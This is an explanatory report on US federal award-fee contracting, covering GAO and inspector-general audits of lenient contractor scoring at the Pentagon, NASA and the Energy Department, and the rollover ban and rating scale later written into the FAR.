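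Air Force auditors found ineffective evaluations and poorly documented fee decisions, according to the reviews that Snyder collected. A 1991 audit found the evaluation process ineffective on 15 of 17 contracts. Officials had paid $94,000 on six contracts whose contractors had not met minimum requirements. The auditors also found four potential conflicts of interest, including monitors who worked part-time for the contractor they were evaluating. A second audit in 2000 found inadequate documentation of fee decisions at five of ten locations. In at least two cases, the fee-determining official had raised the board's recommended fee significantly without giving a reason.

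The Titan IV, a large military rocket, is the closest match to the programs in GAO's table. Its production contract had an $85 million award-fee pool. Between January 1990 and January 1995, the contractor had large cost increases and fell five years behind on a motor upgrade and two years behind on other work. The board still recommended higher ratings for management and schedule than in earlier reviews, though the auditors thought both areas deserved a marginal rating at best. The auditors attributed the high ratings to poor training of the monitors, ambiguous criteria, and a board that gave technical performance more weight than the award-fee plan allowed.

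The Titan IV audit's finding on training conflicts with GAO's, at least for one program. The Air Force promised better training afterward, and the high figures in GAO's questionnaire may partly reflect such improvements. Median payouts were still about 90 percent when GAO did its audit, so more training had not produced a wide spread of scores. The board's preference for technical performance is also a separate problem from ignorance, and it fits Gill's description of officials who cared more about whether a weapon worked than what it cost.

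### What a low score costs the person who gives it

People who rate employees tend to rate them higher than they deserve, which researchers call leniency bias, and to bunch ratings together, which they call centrality bias. The Pentagon's scores look like both, but a high score is lenient only if the rater had reason to give a lower one. GAO did not report asking board members what scores they privately thought their contractors deserved.

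Researchers have studied a similar question about teacher ratings. *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour 2017) found that in the vast majority of 24 states that had made major reforms to teacher evaluation, evaluators still rated fewer than 1 percent of teachers unsatisfactory. Evaluators surveyed in one urban district in 2012-13 thought, on average, that 27.1 percent of the teachers in their schools were below proficient, but only 6.6 percent of teachers received such a rating. Two years later the figures were more than 19 percent and 6.3 percent (Brown University 2017). These evaluators did not give low ratings to all the teachers they considered weak, so better information alone would not have closed the gap.

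The principals that Kraft and Gilmour interviewed named lack of time as one reason. A low rating presumably takes more work, because the principal has to document the problem and be ready to defend the decision. Contracting boards have the same difficulty, because a contractor can appeal a low score and is unlikely to appeal a high one. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that contracts could not exclude award-fee decisions from the ordinary disputes process. Boards therefore need evidence to defend a low score, and the Air Force audits suggest that many did not have it.

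Ratings also rise when they have consequences. In a study summarized in the Fordham Institute's *How stakes affect the accuracy and efficacy of teacher ratings*, principals rated teachers once for researchers, with nothing at stake, and again a few weeks later in official reviews. Both sets of ratings were quite positive, but the official ones were higher. Principals officially rated many teachers "effective" or "highly effective" after calling them ineffective in private. The official ratings were still somewhat informative, because the teachers with the highest ratings produced more growth in student achievement. Similarly, the worse of GAO's four weapons programs received somewhat smaller shares of fee.

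Personal relationships also affect ratings. Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that leniency and bunching both increased when managers had strong relationships with their employees and when information about the employees' work was hard to gather. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarizes a study in which supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had supervised longer, even though the company used a forced distribution, which limits how many employees can receive each rating.

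Weapons programs fit both conditions well. The program office may work with the same contractor for a decade, often cannot replace it without starting over, and depends on it for information about the work. Most board members come from that office and must keep working with the contractor after they score it. They need its cooperation when requirements change or funding arrives late.

In some ways, a board has less reason than a manager to be strict. A private firm keeps the money when a manager denies a bonus, but a program office may gain nothing by withholding fee and can even lose the money, as the Joint Strike Fighter program did when Congress cut its budget. A low score is also written evidence that the program is in trouble, and Walker testified that programs had to compete for funding every year. Board members may have contributed to the trouble themselves, through late decisions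 or changed requirements. Employee ratings are an imperfect comparison, because an employee's bad review does not always reflect on the supervisor's own project.

Boards also have safeguards that many supervisors lack. They decide as a group, and a fee-determining official reviews their recommendation. Some companies similarly have a calibration committee review supervisors' ratings. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, by Grabner, Kunneke and Moers, examines how such committees can give supervisors a reason to correct their own errors.

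The fee-determining official's power to overrule a board gives its members little reason to score accurately unless someone holds inaccurate scores against them. The process that GAO described has no step for comparing a board's past scores with how the program turned out. One Intercontinental Ballistic Missile program did at least make the contractor's payment depend on later results, by letting the government take back fee from earlier periods if overruns or performance deficiencies came to light afterward.

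## Did NASA and the Energy Department pay the same way?

On paper, NASA had corrected most of the practices that GAO criticized at the Pentagon about a decade before GAO criticized them. In the early 1990s the agency's inspector general and its own internal studies concluded that NASA paid excessive fees, let contractors re-earn fee they had lost, and put too little weight on results. NASA then rewrote its rules and revised its guide to award fees three times between 1994 and 2001. By 2005 NASA's policy included the following:

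- Service contracts could have no rollover and no base fee.
- On end-item contracts, which buy a finished product such as a satellite, the base fee could not exceed 3 percent of estimated cost.
- All award-fee contracts used the same 100-point scale, and a score below 61 earned nothing.
- If a plan gave its criteria explicit weights, cost control had to count for at least 25 percent.
- Officials were to prefer criteria based on outcomes, keep the number of subfactors small, and use an award fee only if its benefits exceeded the cost of running it.

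The chairman of the House Science Committee asked GAO whether NASA followed this policy. NASA relied on award fees far more than the Pentagon did. Cost-plus-award-fee contracts accounted for 48 percent of NASA's contract dollars in fiscal years 2002 through 2004, while award-fee contracts accounted for 13 percent of the Pentagon's from 1999 through 2003.

GAO's *NASA Procurement* (2007) examined NASA's ten largest award-fee contracts, which had a combined estimated value of more than $31 billion. NASA had paid between 80 and 99 percent of the available fee on each contract. The average was 90 percent, for a total of almost $1 billion. GAO had also estimated that the median Pentagon contract paid 90 percent.

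### Three late and expensive space projects

GAO could assess only three of the ten contracts against cost and schedule goals. Those three were end-item contracts, and the other seven were for services.

| Contract | Cost at the start | Later cost | Delay | Award fee paid | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | $5.6 billion | $13 billion | 8 years | $425.3 million | 92% |
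| Earth Observing System data system | $766 million | $1.2 billion | More than 2 years | $103.2 million | 97% |
| Landsat-7 satellite | $342.7 million | $409.6 million | 9 months | More than $17 million | 99% |

In March 1993, NASA awarded Hughes the Earth Observing System contract for a system to process data from the agency's Earth science satellites. Raytheon later bought the Hughes business and took over the work. Technical problems, delays and poor cost control led to a major restructuring of the contract.

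The contractor received $103.2 million, or 97 percent of the available fee, so it lost about $3 million of a possible $106 million or so. The contract's cost had grown by more than $430 million, so the contractor lost less than one cent of fee for each dollar of growth.

On NASA's scale, 97 is an "excellent" score, which NASA reserved in its guide for exemplary work done "in a timely, efficient and economical manner". If the board gave cost control a weight of 25 percent, it must have scored cost control at least 88 to reach 97 overall, even with perfect marks for everything else. GAO did not publish the weights or the individual ratings, and NASA awarded the contract before it revised its guide, so the board may have used a different formula. But it is hard to see how any plan that gave cost and schedule much weight could have produced 97 percent.

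The contractor may not have caused all of the contract's growth. GAO listed the fee pool as 9.9 percent of the contract's value, which would be about $76 million on the original $766 million, but the pool was about $30 million larger. Agencies normally add fee when they add work, but not when a contractor overruns, so NASA probably added work. GAO did not separate growth due to new work from growth due to overruns.

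The space station figures are even harder to interpret. The contract's scope grew, the loss of the shuttle Columbia delayed assembly, and the international partners caused some delays. Boeing, the contractor, also had its own cost overruns and expected another $76 million in overruns by the end of the contract. GAO said it had not determined who was responsible for the problems on any of these contracts, and it drew no conclusion about whether any particular fee was appropriate.

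NASA's best case for a high fee was Landsat-7, because the 99 percent included six years of payments that depended on the satellite meeting the government's requirements in orbit. But the Air Force, which first ran the program, had estimated $372.4 million for a contract that included the satellite's main instrument. NASA bought the instrument separately, and the remaining work still cost $409.6 million.

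As with the Pentagon's four troubled programs, the contract whose costs grew the most received the smallest share of its fee, and the one whose costs grew the least received the largest. The boards seem to have noticed the difference, but a contract with 131 percent cost growth and another with 20 percent received shares only seven percentage points apart.

### How NASA departed from its own guidance

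NASA's guide warned that a long list of criteria would dilute the importance of each one. NASA nevertheless judged the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for the agency, on 96 subfactors in fiscal year 2004 and 108 in 2005. If all 108 had counted equally, failing one completely would have cost less than 1 percent of the fee. The laboratory's roughly 500 active task orders partly explain the length of the list, but NASA cut it to 57 in 2006 and planned 45 for 2007.

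The Landsat-7 plan had 38 subfactors and nine further criteria, such as resourcefulness and communication. Some subfactors covered the contractor's procedures, including the quality of its scheduling system and the weekly scheduling of teleconferences.

GAO also found no documented cost-benefit analysis for any of the ten contracts. NASA's guide conservatively estimated that running the award-fee process on a five-year contract would cost about $387,000. Since the contracts averaged more than $3 billion, calculating administrative costs would probably not have changed NASA's choice. The main uncertainty was the benefits, which NASA had not assessed since it rewrote its policy in the 1990s.

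Most of these departures did not break any rules. The guide gave preference to outcome criteria but allowed others, and GAO acknowledged that each contract had some outcome criteria. NASA officials said they were satisfied with the results, and the agency accepted all three of GAO's recommendations.

These departures explain only part of the high payments. NASA had banned rollover on service contracts but still paid 80 to 91 percent of the fee on the seven it had. Its rule against paying for a score below 61 had little effect when boards gave scores in the 80s and 90s. The ten contracts were the agency's largest, not a random sample, but they suggest that a stricter plan does not lower payments much if scoring remains generous.

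The scale encouraged some generosity. Satisfactory work, defined as meeting or slightly exceeding minimum standards, scored 61 to 70. But GAO later noted that the same guide, as a general guideline, placed a contractor who satisfactorily met its commitments in the "good" range, 71 to 80.

A contractor could earn most of its fee and still lose future work. Lockheed Martin earned 80 percent of the available fee on its Consolidated Space Operations contract, for running NASA's space communications and data services, which tied for the lowest share among the ten contracts. NASA then chose not to use its option to extend the contract for another five years. GAO did not give the reason, but if NASA was dissatisfied, losing the extension probably hurt the company more than losing a fifth of its fee.

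### Energy's experiment with measurable targets

The Department of Energy hires companies and universities to run government-owned laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites under management and operating contracts, an arrangement that dates from the Manhattan Project. The department reimburses their costs, and for decades it generally also paid them a fixed fee regardless of performance.

By the early 1990s, the Energy Department had a poor record of controlling its contractors. It started 80 major projects between 1980 and 1996 and stopped 31 of them before completion, after spending more than $10 billion, according to GAO figures in Government Executive's *Contract Reform Is Risky Business* (1999). Of the 34 still under way, 27 had overruns averaging more than 70 percent. In 1994 a reform team recommended contracts with specific objectives and fees for meeting them. Many of the new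 fees were incentive fees with written targets, which should have left less room for leniency than fees that depended on a board's judgment.

The targets did not prevent this at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. *The Fiscal Year 1996 Performance Based Incentive Program at the Savannah River Operations Office* (1998), by the Energy Department's inspector general, examined 19 of the 39 incentives the site had offered Westinghouse, its operator. One covered environmental cleanup work that a 1993 estimate had put at $139.9 million. Westinghouse would earn a "superior" fee of $1.445 million for doing the work at 25 percent below the estimate, or $500,000 for 20 percent below.

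The payments then went as follows:

1. By July 1996 Westinghouse had saved $14 million, or 10 percent. The site paid the full superior fee.
2. The site created a second incentive with money that Westinghouse had failed to earn elsewhere. It offered $700,000 for raising the savings to $21 million, and Westinghouse collected all of it.
3. Westinghouse finished the year with savings of $25.6 million, or 18.3 percent, which was below even the 20 percent standard.

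Westinghouse therefore received $2.145 million for a result that would have earned nothing under the percentage standards. The confusion arose because the contract set a 25 percent standard in one place and a $14 million target in another. Two site officials, including the contracting officer, told the inspectors that Westinghouse had to meet the percentage. The site's acting manager later wrote that both sides had understood $14 million to be enough, as part of a two-year goal. The inspectors dropped their proposal to recover the money.

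The formula left officials discretion because its terms were unclear. They had to decide what the target meant, and their decision favored the contractor. Using unearned money for a second incentive resembles the rollover that GAO later found at the Pentagon.

In another case, the site paid Westinghouse $380,000 to get a storage basin ready to receive spent nuclear fuel. Westinghouse was supposed to prove the basin was ready by unloading two casks, but a state lawsuit blocked the shipments, so officials accepted a dry run instead. The site's award-fee board later listed delays in the basin's readiness as a "notable deficiency" because Westinghouse had not finished a safety analysis or written a procedure for unloading a cask. The acting manager replied that the board was describing a different kind of cask, which the incentive did not cover. If he was wrong, the board had used its judgment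 to catch a problem that officials missed when they paid for a measurable milestone.

The Energy Department's inspector general had found similar problems at three other sites. The Nevada office set some milestones after the contractor had already done the work, Rocky Flats in Colorado paid for cost-reduction ideas that were not innovative, and the contractor at the Richland office in Washington State agreed to pay back $2.5 million in fees and penalties. In a separate 2001 audit, the inspector general concluded that the department was "rewarding a level of effort" instead of performance.

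### Paying for science

The reform also reached the department's laboratories, where good targets were harder to write. GAO's *National Laboratories* (1999) covered the 18 contractor-run laboratories. Only nine had performance fees, and most of the others still had fixed fees. The number of performance measures ranged from seven at Ames Laboratory in Iowa to about 250 at the Idaho laboratory.

Energy officials disagreed about whether a fee improved scientific work. The department kept fixed fees at Sandia and Oak Ridge because it considered their contractors' work superior and worried that incentives would distract them from other essential tasks. Stanford University took no fee for running its accelerator laboratory because it believed a fee would not motivate performance and might harm the science. One field official told GAO that the list of measures was too long, but that a contractor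 might neglect any activity left off it.

If the list of performance measures is long, each one is worth almost nothing to the contractor, but if it is short, the contractor can ignore whatever is left out. One solution is to let officials judge the work as a whole. The laboratories already used a form of this for science, relying mainly on outside experts' reviews and contractors' self-assessments.

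The laboratories' fees totaled more than $100 million in fiscal year 1998, and the department had not evaluated whether the fees improved performance or reduced costs. According to Government Executive's *GAO, DOE exchange performance-based barbs* (1999), the department insisted that its own assessments showed a positive effect. GAO answered that those assessments had not focused on the laboratories. Contractors said the new approach clarified what the department wanted, but most of them and the department's field staff attributed productivity gains to other changes, such as internal streamlining.

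### Award fees by default

By 2008 the Energy Department was using award fees by default for its site operators. GAO objected in its 2009 review of five agencies, because a default bypasses the case-by-case analysis that federal rules require. The department also had no common definition of satisfactory work or of the fee it should earn, so its divisions wrote their own.

The Office of Science, which oversees many of the laboratories, replaced ratings such as "satisfactory" and "excellent" with letter grades and numerical scores in 2007. Its system could have paid up to 84 percent of the fee for work that did not meet expectations, compared with 91 percent for work that did. Work graded C, which missed a number of expectations with possible harm to the laboratory and its mission, could earn 38 percent.

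A laboratory that met expectations earned 91 percent of the fee, so it could gain only another 9 percent by doing better. Contracting officers disagreed about what "meeting expectations" meant. Some thought satisfactory work was enough, and others required exceptional work. Paying 91 percent would be reasonable if the expectations were very high, but the office did not tell its staff which standard to use.

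The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons and is a separately organized agency within the Energy Department, had a stricter system that paid no fee for unsatisfactory work. At one site with several missions, some contracts barred any fee for unsatisfactory performance, while others allowed a reduced fee.

GAO did not publish separate payment figures for the two divisions, so its review cannot show whether the stricter system led to lower fees. The department as a whole paid 91 percent of the available fee in the median evaluation period in fiscal years 2005 through 2008.

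The Energy Department continued to pay high fees after that review. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2019) covered 239 annual evaluations of site operators from fiscal years 2006 through 2016, and the median payment was 94 percent of the available award and incentive fees. At 17 of the 24 sites or parts of sites that the department rated separately, the fee never fell below the level that federal rules associate with "very good" work. The exceptions included three contractors that received half or less of the available fees after serious safety or security failures.

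The same evaluations contained little about cost. In the reports for fiscal year 2016, GAO counted 441 places where officials discussed cost performance, only 48 of which concerned cost-effectiveness. Energy officials explained that nobody can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come or what it will cost. That is a good reason not to score research against a budget, but administration and support made up roughly 25 to 50 percent of the operators' costs in 2015, and the officials agreed that they could measure cost performance more easily in those areas.

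### Homeland Security and Health and Human Services

The 2009 review also covered two departments with smaller award-fee programs. One of them, the Department of Health and Human Services, had no award-fee guidance of its own, and its offices wrote very different plans. For satisfactory work, a contract for running animal research facilities paid 35 percent of the fee, while a contract for Medicare services paid nothing. A National Cancer Institute contract allowed up to 59 percent of the fee for work that failed to meet customer requirements. A call-center contract had 19 scoring categories, some of which rewarded effort, such as scheduling enough staff for the expected number of calls.

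At the Department of Homeland Security, a company that maintained aircraft for Customs and Border Protection switched to a more expensive method of hazardous-waste disposal to reduce its own risk, without consulting the government. Evaluators called its approach "egregious" but gave it a score of 70, the lowest that still earned a fee, because they reasoned that paying no fee would ignore its work in other areas. When the company failed to fix the problems the evaluators had identified, it received no fee for the next two periods.

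The evaluators used the award fee reasonably. They warned the contractor, paid the minimum, and then stopped paying when the warning had no effect. The case also shows why it is hard to score many kinds of work together, since the company's good maintenance reduced the consequences of a serious lapse.

### What the agencies had in common

The table compares the fee plans with the median share of available fee that agencies paid per evaluation period. The Pentagon's figures come from GAO's 2005 audit and the others from its 2009 review, which included only three NASA contracts.

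| Agency | Fee for satisfactory work | Fee for worse work | Median share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 70 percent or more on about half of contracts | Some plans paid for marginal work | 93% |
| NASA | 61 to 70 percent | None | 90% |
| Energy | No common level | Up to 84 percent at the Office of Science, none for unsatisfactory work at the nuclear weapons agency | 91% |
| Health and Human Services | From nothing to 80 percent | Up to 59 percent on one contract | 95% |
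| Homeland Security | No common level | None under department guidance | 83% |

NASA used a strict scale and the Energy Department used a mix of methods, but their median payments were one percentage point apart. Only Homeland Security paid noticeably less, and its rule against paying for unsatisfactory work cannot explain much of the difference, because the department amended its award-fee guidance after December 2007, near the end of the period that GAO studied. NASA also had a similar rule but paid 90 percent.

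The medians understate how much money contractors lost. Energy paid $830 million of the $978 million available in those years, or 85 percent, six points below its median. Homeland Security paid 78 percent of its available dollars, and Health and Human Services paid 87 percent. Either the periods with the most money at stake tended to score lower, or a few very low scores pulled the totals down. GAO did not publish the breakdown needed to tell which.

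None of the five agencies had a method for testing whether award fees improved contractors' work. Officials told GAO that they judged a contract by whether the contractor met the program's goals and could not separate the fee's effect from that of other motives, such as the contractor's wish to protect its reputation.

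## What rules changed after the audits?

Between 2006 and 2010, the government replaced agencies' differing policies on award fees with one binding regulation. The regulation banned rollover, barred any award fee for unsatisfactory work, and capped the fee for satisfactory work at half the amount available. All three limits are still in force.

### From a Pentagon memo to a government-wide rule

The Pentagon acted first, about three months after GAO published its audit. In a memo of March 29, 2006, it told its staff to tie award fees to outcomes, such as design reviews and system demonstrations. A demonstration can show whether a system works, but a contractor can pass a design review years before anyone discovers that the design is flawed. The memo also ruled out award fees for less-than-satisfactory work and said that satisfactory work should earn considerably less than excellent work.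 A year later, the Pentagon set the percentage of the available fee that each rating could earn.

Congress then turned much of this policy into a legal duty. Section 814 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007, which became law in October 2006, applied only to the Pentagon. According to GAO, Congress required the department to write guidance that would:

- define acquisition outcomes in terms of cost, schedule and performance;
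- explain how to recognize "excellent" or "superior" work;
- set the share of the fee, if any, for each level of performance from satisfactory to excellent;
- bar award fees for work that was below satisfactory or did not meet the contract's basic requirements;
- specify when, if ever, officials could use rollover;
- include measures of whether award and incentive fees improved contractors' work.

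The Pentagon responded with a second memo on April 24, 2007, which set five ratings and a fee range for each. If officials could set objective targets for part of the work but wanted to judge the rest, contracting officers were to combine an incentive fee, calculated by formula, for the measurable part with an award fee for the rest. Some existing programs were exempt, including the Joint Strike Fighter, although its managers changed their award-fee plan anyway.

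The White House Office of Management and Budget extended the main ideas to the rest of the government on December 4, 2007. Its procurement staff wrote to federal agencies' chief acquisition officers and senior procurement executives, directing them to update their policies. Agencies were to link award fees to outcomes, limit rollover to exceptional circumstances, pay clearly more for excellent work than for satisfactory, and pay nothing for unsatisfactory work. That month, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to link award fees to outcomes in the department's appropriations act.

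The budget office relied on each agency to pass on its memo, and GAO found that many officials at the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not know what it contained. In October 2008 Congress went further with Section 867 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2009, which ordered that the FAR be amended by mid-October 2009 to apply the Pentagon's requirements to all other executive agencies. Contracting officers must follow the FAR even if their own department has written no guidance.

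The councils that maintain the FAR issued an interim rule on October 14, 2009, and a final rule in 2010. The rules required every award-fee contract to have an evaluation board and a written plan, and every plan to use the same rating scale. Officials had to analyze costs and benefits before choosing an award fee. Agencies also had to collect data on the fees they paid and evaluate whether the fees worked.

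### What the rollover ban covers

The councils prohibited rollover in their interim rule, going further than Congress had required. Congress had asked only for direction on when, if ever, officials could use it, and the Pentagon and the budget office had allowed it in exceptional circumstances.

Some commenters defended rollover as an effective incentive if officials used it properly, but the councils kept the ban in the final version. The FAR defines rollover as moving fee that the contractor has already had "an opportunity to earn". As GAO explained, officials can still move fee between periods before the contractor has been scored on it, for instance when the government has caused a delay.

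### What "satisfactory" earns under each scale

The table compares the scale in the Pentagon's 2007 memo, the one in NASA's award-fee guide at the time of GAO's 2009 review, and the one the councils put in the FAR. The percentages are shares of the available fee.

| Rating level | Pentagon, 2007 | NASA guide, 2009 | FAR, since October 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Outstanding: 90 to 100% | Excellent: 91 to 100% | Excellent: 91 to 100% |
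| Next | Excellent: 75 to 90% | Very good: 81 to 90% | Very good: 76 to 90% |
| Middle | Good: 50 to 75% | Good: 71 to 80% | Good: 51 to 75% |
| Low | Satisfactory: no more than 50% | Satisfactory: 61 to 70% | Satisfactory: no more than 50% |
| Lowest | Unsatisfactory: 0% | Poor/unsatisfactory: 0% | Unsatisfactory: 0% |

The FAR percentages are close to the Pentagon's, but the FAR's rating definitions are much stricter. Under the Pentagon's scale, a contractor that met the contract's basic requirements and at least 90 percent of the criteria in the award-fee plan was "outstanding". Under the FAR, a contractor has to exceed some of the significant criteria to rate "good", many to rate "very good" and almost all to rate "excellent". A contractor that met every criterion but exceeded none would have earned at least 90 percent of the fee under the Pentagon's scale, but it can earn no more than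 50 percent under the FAR because it would rate no higher than "satisfactory".

In practice the difference may be smaller. Whoever writes an award-fee plan decides how demanding the criteria are, and a contractor can easily exceed lenient ones. The FAR also does not define "some", "many" or "almost all", whereas the Pentagon's scale used numbers.

NASA's old scale was more generous than the FAR to satisfactory contractors but harsher on those whose performance was uneven. A contractor that fell below minimum standards in even one area was supposed to be rated poor and receive no fee. Under the FAR, work is unsatisfactory only if the contractor fails to meet overall cost, schedule and technical requirements "in the aggregate". That wording seems to let a board offset an overrun with strong engineering, which matters because the Air Force board for the Titan IV rocket had already given technical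 performance too much weight.

NASA (2011) issued an interim rule to bring its regulations into line with the FAR. Its current scale, in *Award fee evaluation rating*, converts ratings into scores out of 100. Satisfactory work now scores exactly 50, down from 61 to 70, and any lower score earns no fee. NASA chose the maximum the FAR allows for satisfactory work, but an agency could set the figure at 20 percent or zero.

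### Should satisfactory work earn anything?

The 50 percent cap was a compromise between GAO, which had wanted award fees only for work above satisfactory, and the Pentagon, which had defended paying some fee for satisfactory work. Congress left the question open in section 814 by asking what share, "if any", each level of performance should earn.

Whether the Pentagon was right depends on what other profit the contract offers. The hypothetical $200 million contract has no base fee, so under GAO's recommendation a contractor that did everything the contract required would make no profit. Few companies would accept those terms. Under the cap, the same contractor could earn up to $1 million of the $2 million available every six months, which is 5 percent of its costs.

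Now suppose the contract splits the same $2 million into a base fee of $600,000, the most the Pentagon allows on $20 million of costs, and an award fee of $1.4 million. Under GAO's recommendation, a satisfactory contractor would still earn the $600,000. Under the cap, it can earn up to $1.3 million, because it can receive as much as $700,000 of the award fee on top of a base fee that already pays for acceptable work.

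The Pentagon's argument is therefore strong only for contracts without a base fee, but the same cap applies to contracts that have one. The argument is weakest for fixed-price contracts, where the price already includes a normal profit but the contractor can still collect up to half of the award fee for satisfactory work. A lower cap for contracts that provide some other profit would have answered GAO's objection and still let every contractor earn some profit for satisfactory work.

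In 2009, GAO asked agencies to bar fees for unsatisfactory work and to write criteria that would motivate excellent work, but it did not repeat its earlier recommendation. It also criticized plans that left too little money to reward work that was better than satisfactory.

### The worked example under the new rules

Before the reforms, a contractor with a satisfactory half-year could end up with 94 percent of the $2 million available. Under the FAR rules, the calculation is shorter:

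1. The board rates the half-year satisfactory, and the contractor earns at most 50 percent of the $2 million, or $1 million.
2. The fee-determining official cannot roll over the rest, so the contractor permanently loses at least $1 million.

The contractor used to earn $120,000 less for a satisfactory half-year than for a perfect one. The difference is now at least $1 million, so the contractor has over eight times as much financial incentive to do better.

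This holds only if the board still rates the work satisfactory. If it rates the same half-year "very good," the contractor earns between $1.52 million and $1.8 million without any breach of the rule on percentages. The FAR limits what each rating can pay, but it relies on the board to choose the right rating. Boards could still pay high fees for poor work by rating contractors a level or two higher than they deserve.

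The new scale may also make the lowest rating harder to give. A board that is unsure whether a contractor's work was satisfactory must choose between a rating that can earn the contractor $1 million and one that earns it nothing. NASA's old scale had a larger drop, from $1.22 million to zero.

### The rules in force now

The FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025 after President Trump ordered it to keep only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The council posted new text for each part, and agencies adopted it through class deviations, which are blanket permissions to depart from the codified regulation. Virtually all federal agencies have done so, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley.

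The council left the award-fee rules almost unchanged. In a marked-up comparison of the old and new text by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the rating scale and the wording of the ban on rollover are the same. The council also kept the written plan, the evaluation board, the duty to collect data and the ban on award fees for work below satisfactory. Apart from the looser test of when an award fee is suitable, most of the edits are stylistic, such as "must" for "shall" and "use" for "utilize". The council moved much of the FAR's procedural advice into nonbinding guidance, as Womble Bond Dickinson's *RFO Round Two* (2026) describes, but it kept the award-fee rules in the regulation.

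Most of these rules probably survived because Congress had required them in Section 867. But the statute would have let the council permit rollover in some circumstances, so the council apparently kept the total ban because it judged the ban essential.

The rewrite is not yet permanent. On September 18, 2026, the council published a proposed rule that would add the new text on contract types to the codified FAR. Public comments are due on October 19, and the council has not announced when it will issue a final rule. Until then, contracting officers follow either the codified FAR or the rewritten text, depending on which their agency has adopted. The choice makes little difference to a contractor's fee because both versions have the same scale and ban on rollover.

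The April 2026 executive order on fixed-price contracts has also made it harder to get many large award-fee contracts approved. Rhodes and colleagues also applied its approval requirement to existing contracts with at least 18 months left on July 15, 2026. Agencies have until July 15, 2027, to justify those contracts. The threshold is $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security and $10 million at most civilian agencies, including the Energy Department.

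The Department of Defense's supplement to the FAR, reissued in March 2026, adds further rules. Contracting officers must use objective criteria as much as possible, and they may not choose an award fee just to avoid the work of setting objective targets. The fee-determining official must give the contractor a rating within 45 days of the end of each evaluation period. Officials must also consider reducing the fee if the contractor's actions seriously injure or kill government personnel.

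The supplement also requires officials to hold back at least 40 percent of the award fee for the final evaluation, unless the head of the contracting office approves a smaller share. The hypothetical contract divides its $20 million equally among ten periods, so only 10 percent depends on the last one. With the minimum holdback, $8 million would depend on the final evaluation, and the other nine periods would have about $1.33 million each. The contractor could then earn no more than about $667,000 for a satisfactory rating in any of those nine half-year periods.

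The holdback addresses GAO's complaint that boards scored development work long before anyone could tell whether the product was good. By the final evaluation, officials should know what the program cost, how late it was and whether the system works, and they must base the last payment on those outcomes. According to GAO's 2009 review, NASA went further on contracts for a finished product. It paid the fee in installments but kept all of it at risk until delivery, so NASA could take back what it had already paid if a satellite failed to launch.

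## Did the new rules change what was paid?

The rules almost ended rollover at the Pentagon, but boards kept giving high scores. GAO saw the early effects in its 2009 review, before the FAR banned rollover, when the Pentagon was following its own 2006 and 2007 memos. Auditors later found high scores at NASA too, including on a contract the agency awarded after the FAR rules took effect.

### Rollover at the Pentagon

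GAO reviewed 50 Pentagon contracts. Forty were in its 2005 sample or were follow-ons to contracts in it. The other ten were worth more than $10 million each, and the Pentagon signed them after its new guidance took effect on August 1, 2007. Two of the 50 contracts (4 percent) still used rollover. In 2005 GAO had estimated that 52 percent of all Pentagon award-fee contracts used it. The two groups of contracts are not identical, but they overlap too much for their differences to explain such a large drop.

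Officials held to the new policy even when contractors pushed back. One Air Force contracting officer told GAO that even if he wanted rollover, his fee-determining official would not allow it. On an Air Force satellite program, the contractor earned nothing for a period of unsatisfactory work, then asked in writing for the lost $10 million to be added to the next period's pool, but program officials refused. GAO expected the program to save about $20 million by ending rollover.

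GAO estimated that limiting rollover would save the Pentagon more than $450 million on eight programs between April 2006 and October 2010. It projected what each program would have paid under its old policy, based on how much the program had rolled over in the past. The estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed. But the military services had already told officials to use rollover rarely, so some programs might have cut back without the new policy.

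Part of the $450 million was also a forecast. GAO finished its work in May 2009, and for evaluation periods in fiscal years 2009 and 2010 it assumed that contractors would miss as much fee as they had on average before. If boards raised their first scores once they knew that a contractor would get no second chance, the saving would be smaller. A program can also spend unearned fee on other work under the same contract, in which case the contractor's profit falls but the government's spending may not.

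GAO credited more than $68 million in further savings to clearer criteria, almost all of it from two programs. A missile defense program withheld $39 million for events that did not happen on time. The Joint Strike Fighter program saved almost $29 million in less than two years after it introduced formulas for software performance, military capability and cost control. The formulas covered only about 30 percent of the fee pool, and in those areas the contractor consistently scored lower than it had under the vaguer criteria. The lower scores could reflect worse work, but payments had also fallen when officials rewrote the criteria for the Airborne Laser.

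The formulas saved little compared with the $614 million that Defense Secretary Gates withheld from the same program in 2010. But Lockheed Martin could still earn the withheld money, a second chance that most Pentagon programs had stopped offering.

### High scores under the new policy

Some officials ignored the limits on paying for satisfactory work. In December 2007, four months after the Pentagon's 50 percent cap took effect, the Missile Defense Agency signed a contract that allowed up to 84 percent of the available fee for satisfactory performance. The contract also defined "satisfactory" as meeting most of its requirements, while the Pentagon's definition required meeting all the basic ones. In the hypothetical contract with $2 million available every six months, a contractor could earn up to $1.68 million for satisfactory work under the agency's scale, compared with $1 million under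 the Pentagon's.

Other officials followed the rating scale but gave its top ratings to ordinary work. On an Air Force program providing support services for staff overseas, a contracting official told GAO that the contractor "has to do a pretty bad job" to be rated "good", and even that rating earned more than 85 percent of the available fee. The median payment over eight evaluation periods was 100 percent, although officials regularly wrote in the letters announcing the fee that the contractor had room to improve.

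The Pentagon reported a median of 93 percent of the available fee for calendar year 2007, the same as GAO's earlier estimate for the median evaluation period. This is weak evidence that the new policy failed, because many of the decisions came too early to reflect it. The Pentagon had asked for the data at the same time as it issued the guidance. The Energy Department's median stayed above 90 percent through fiscal year 2016, well after the FAR rules.

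The 2007 data suggested that fees followed results to some extent. For 137 fee decisions, which covered 67 percent of the fees paid, the Pentagon could compare the fee with measures of cost and schedule efficiency. Contractors earned lower fees when either measure was below 90 percent. GAO did not report how much lower, and the Pentagon cautioned that such measures leave out circumstances that a board is supposed to weigh.

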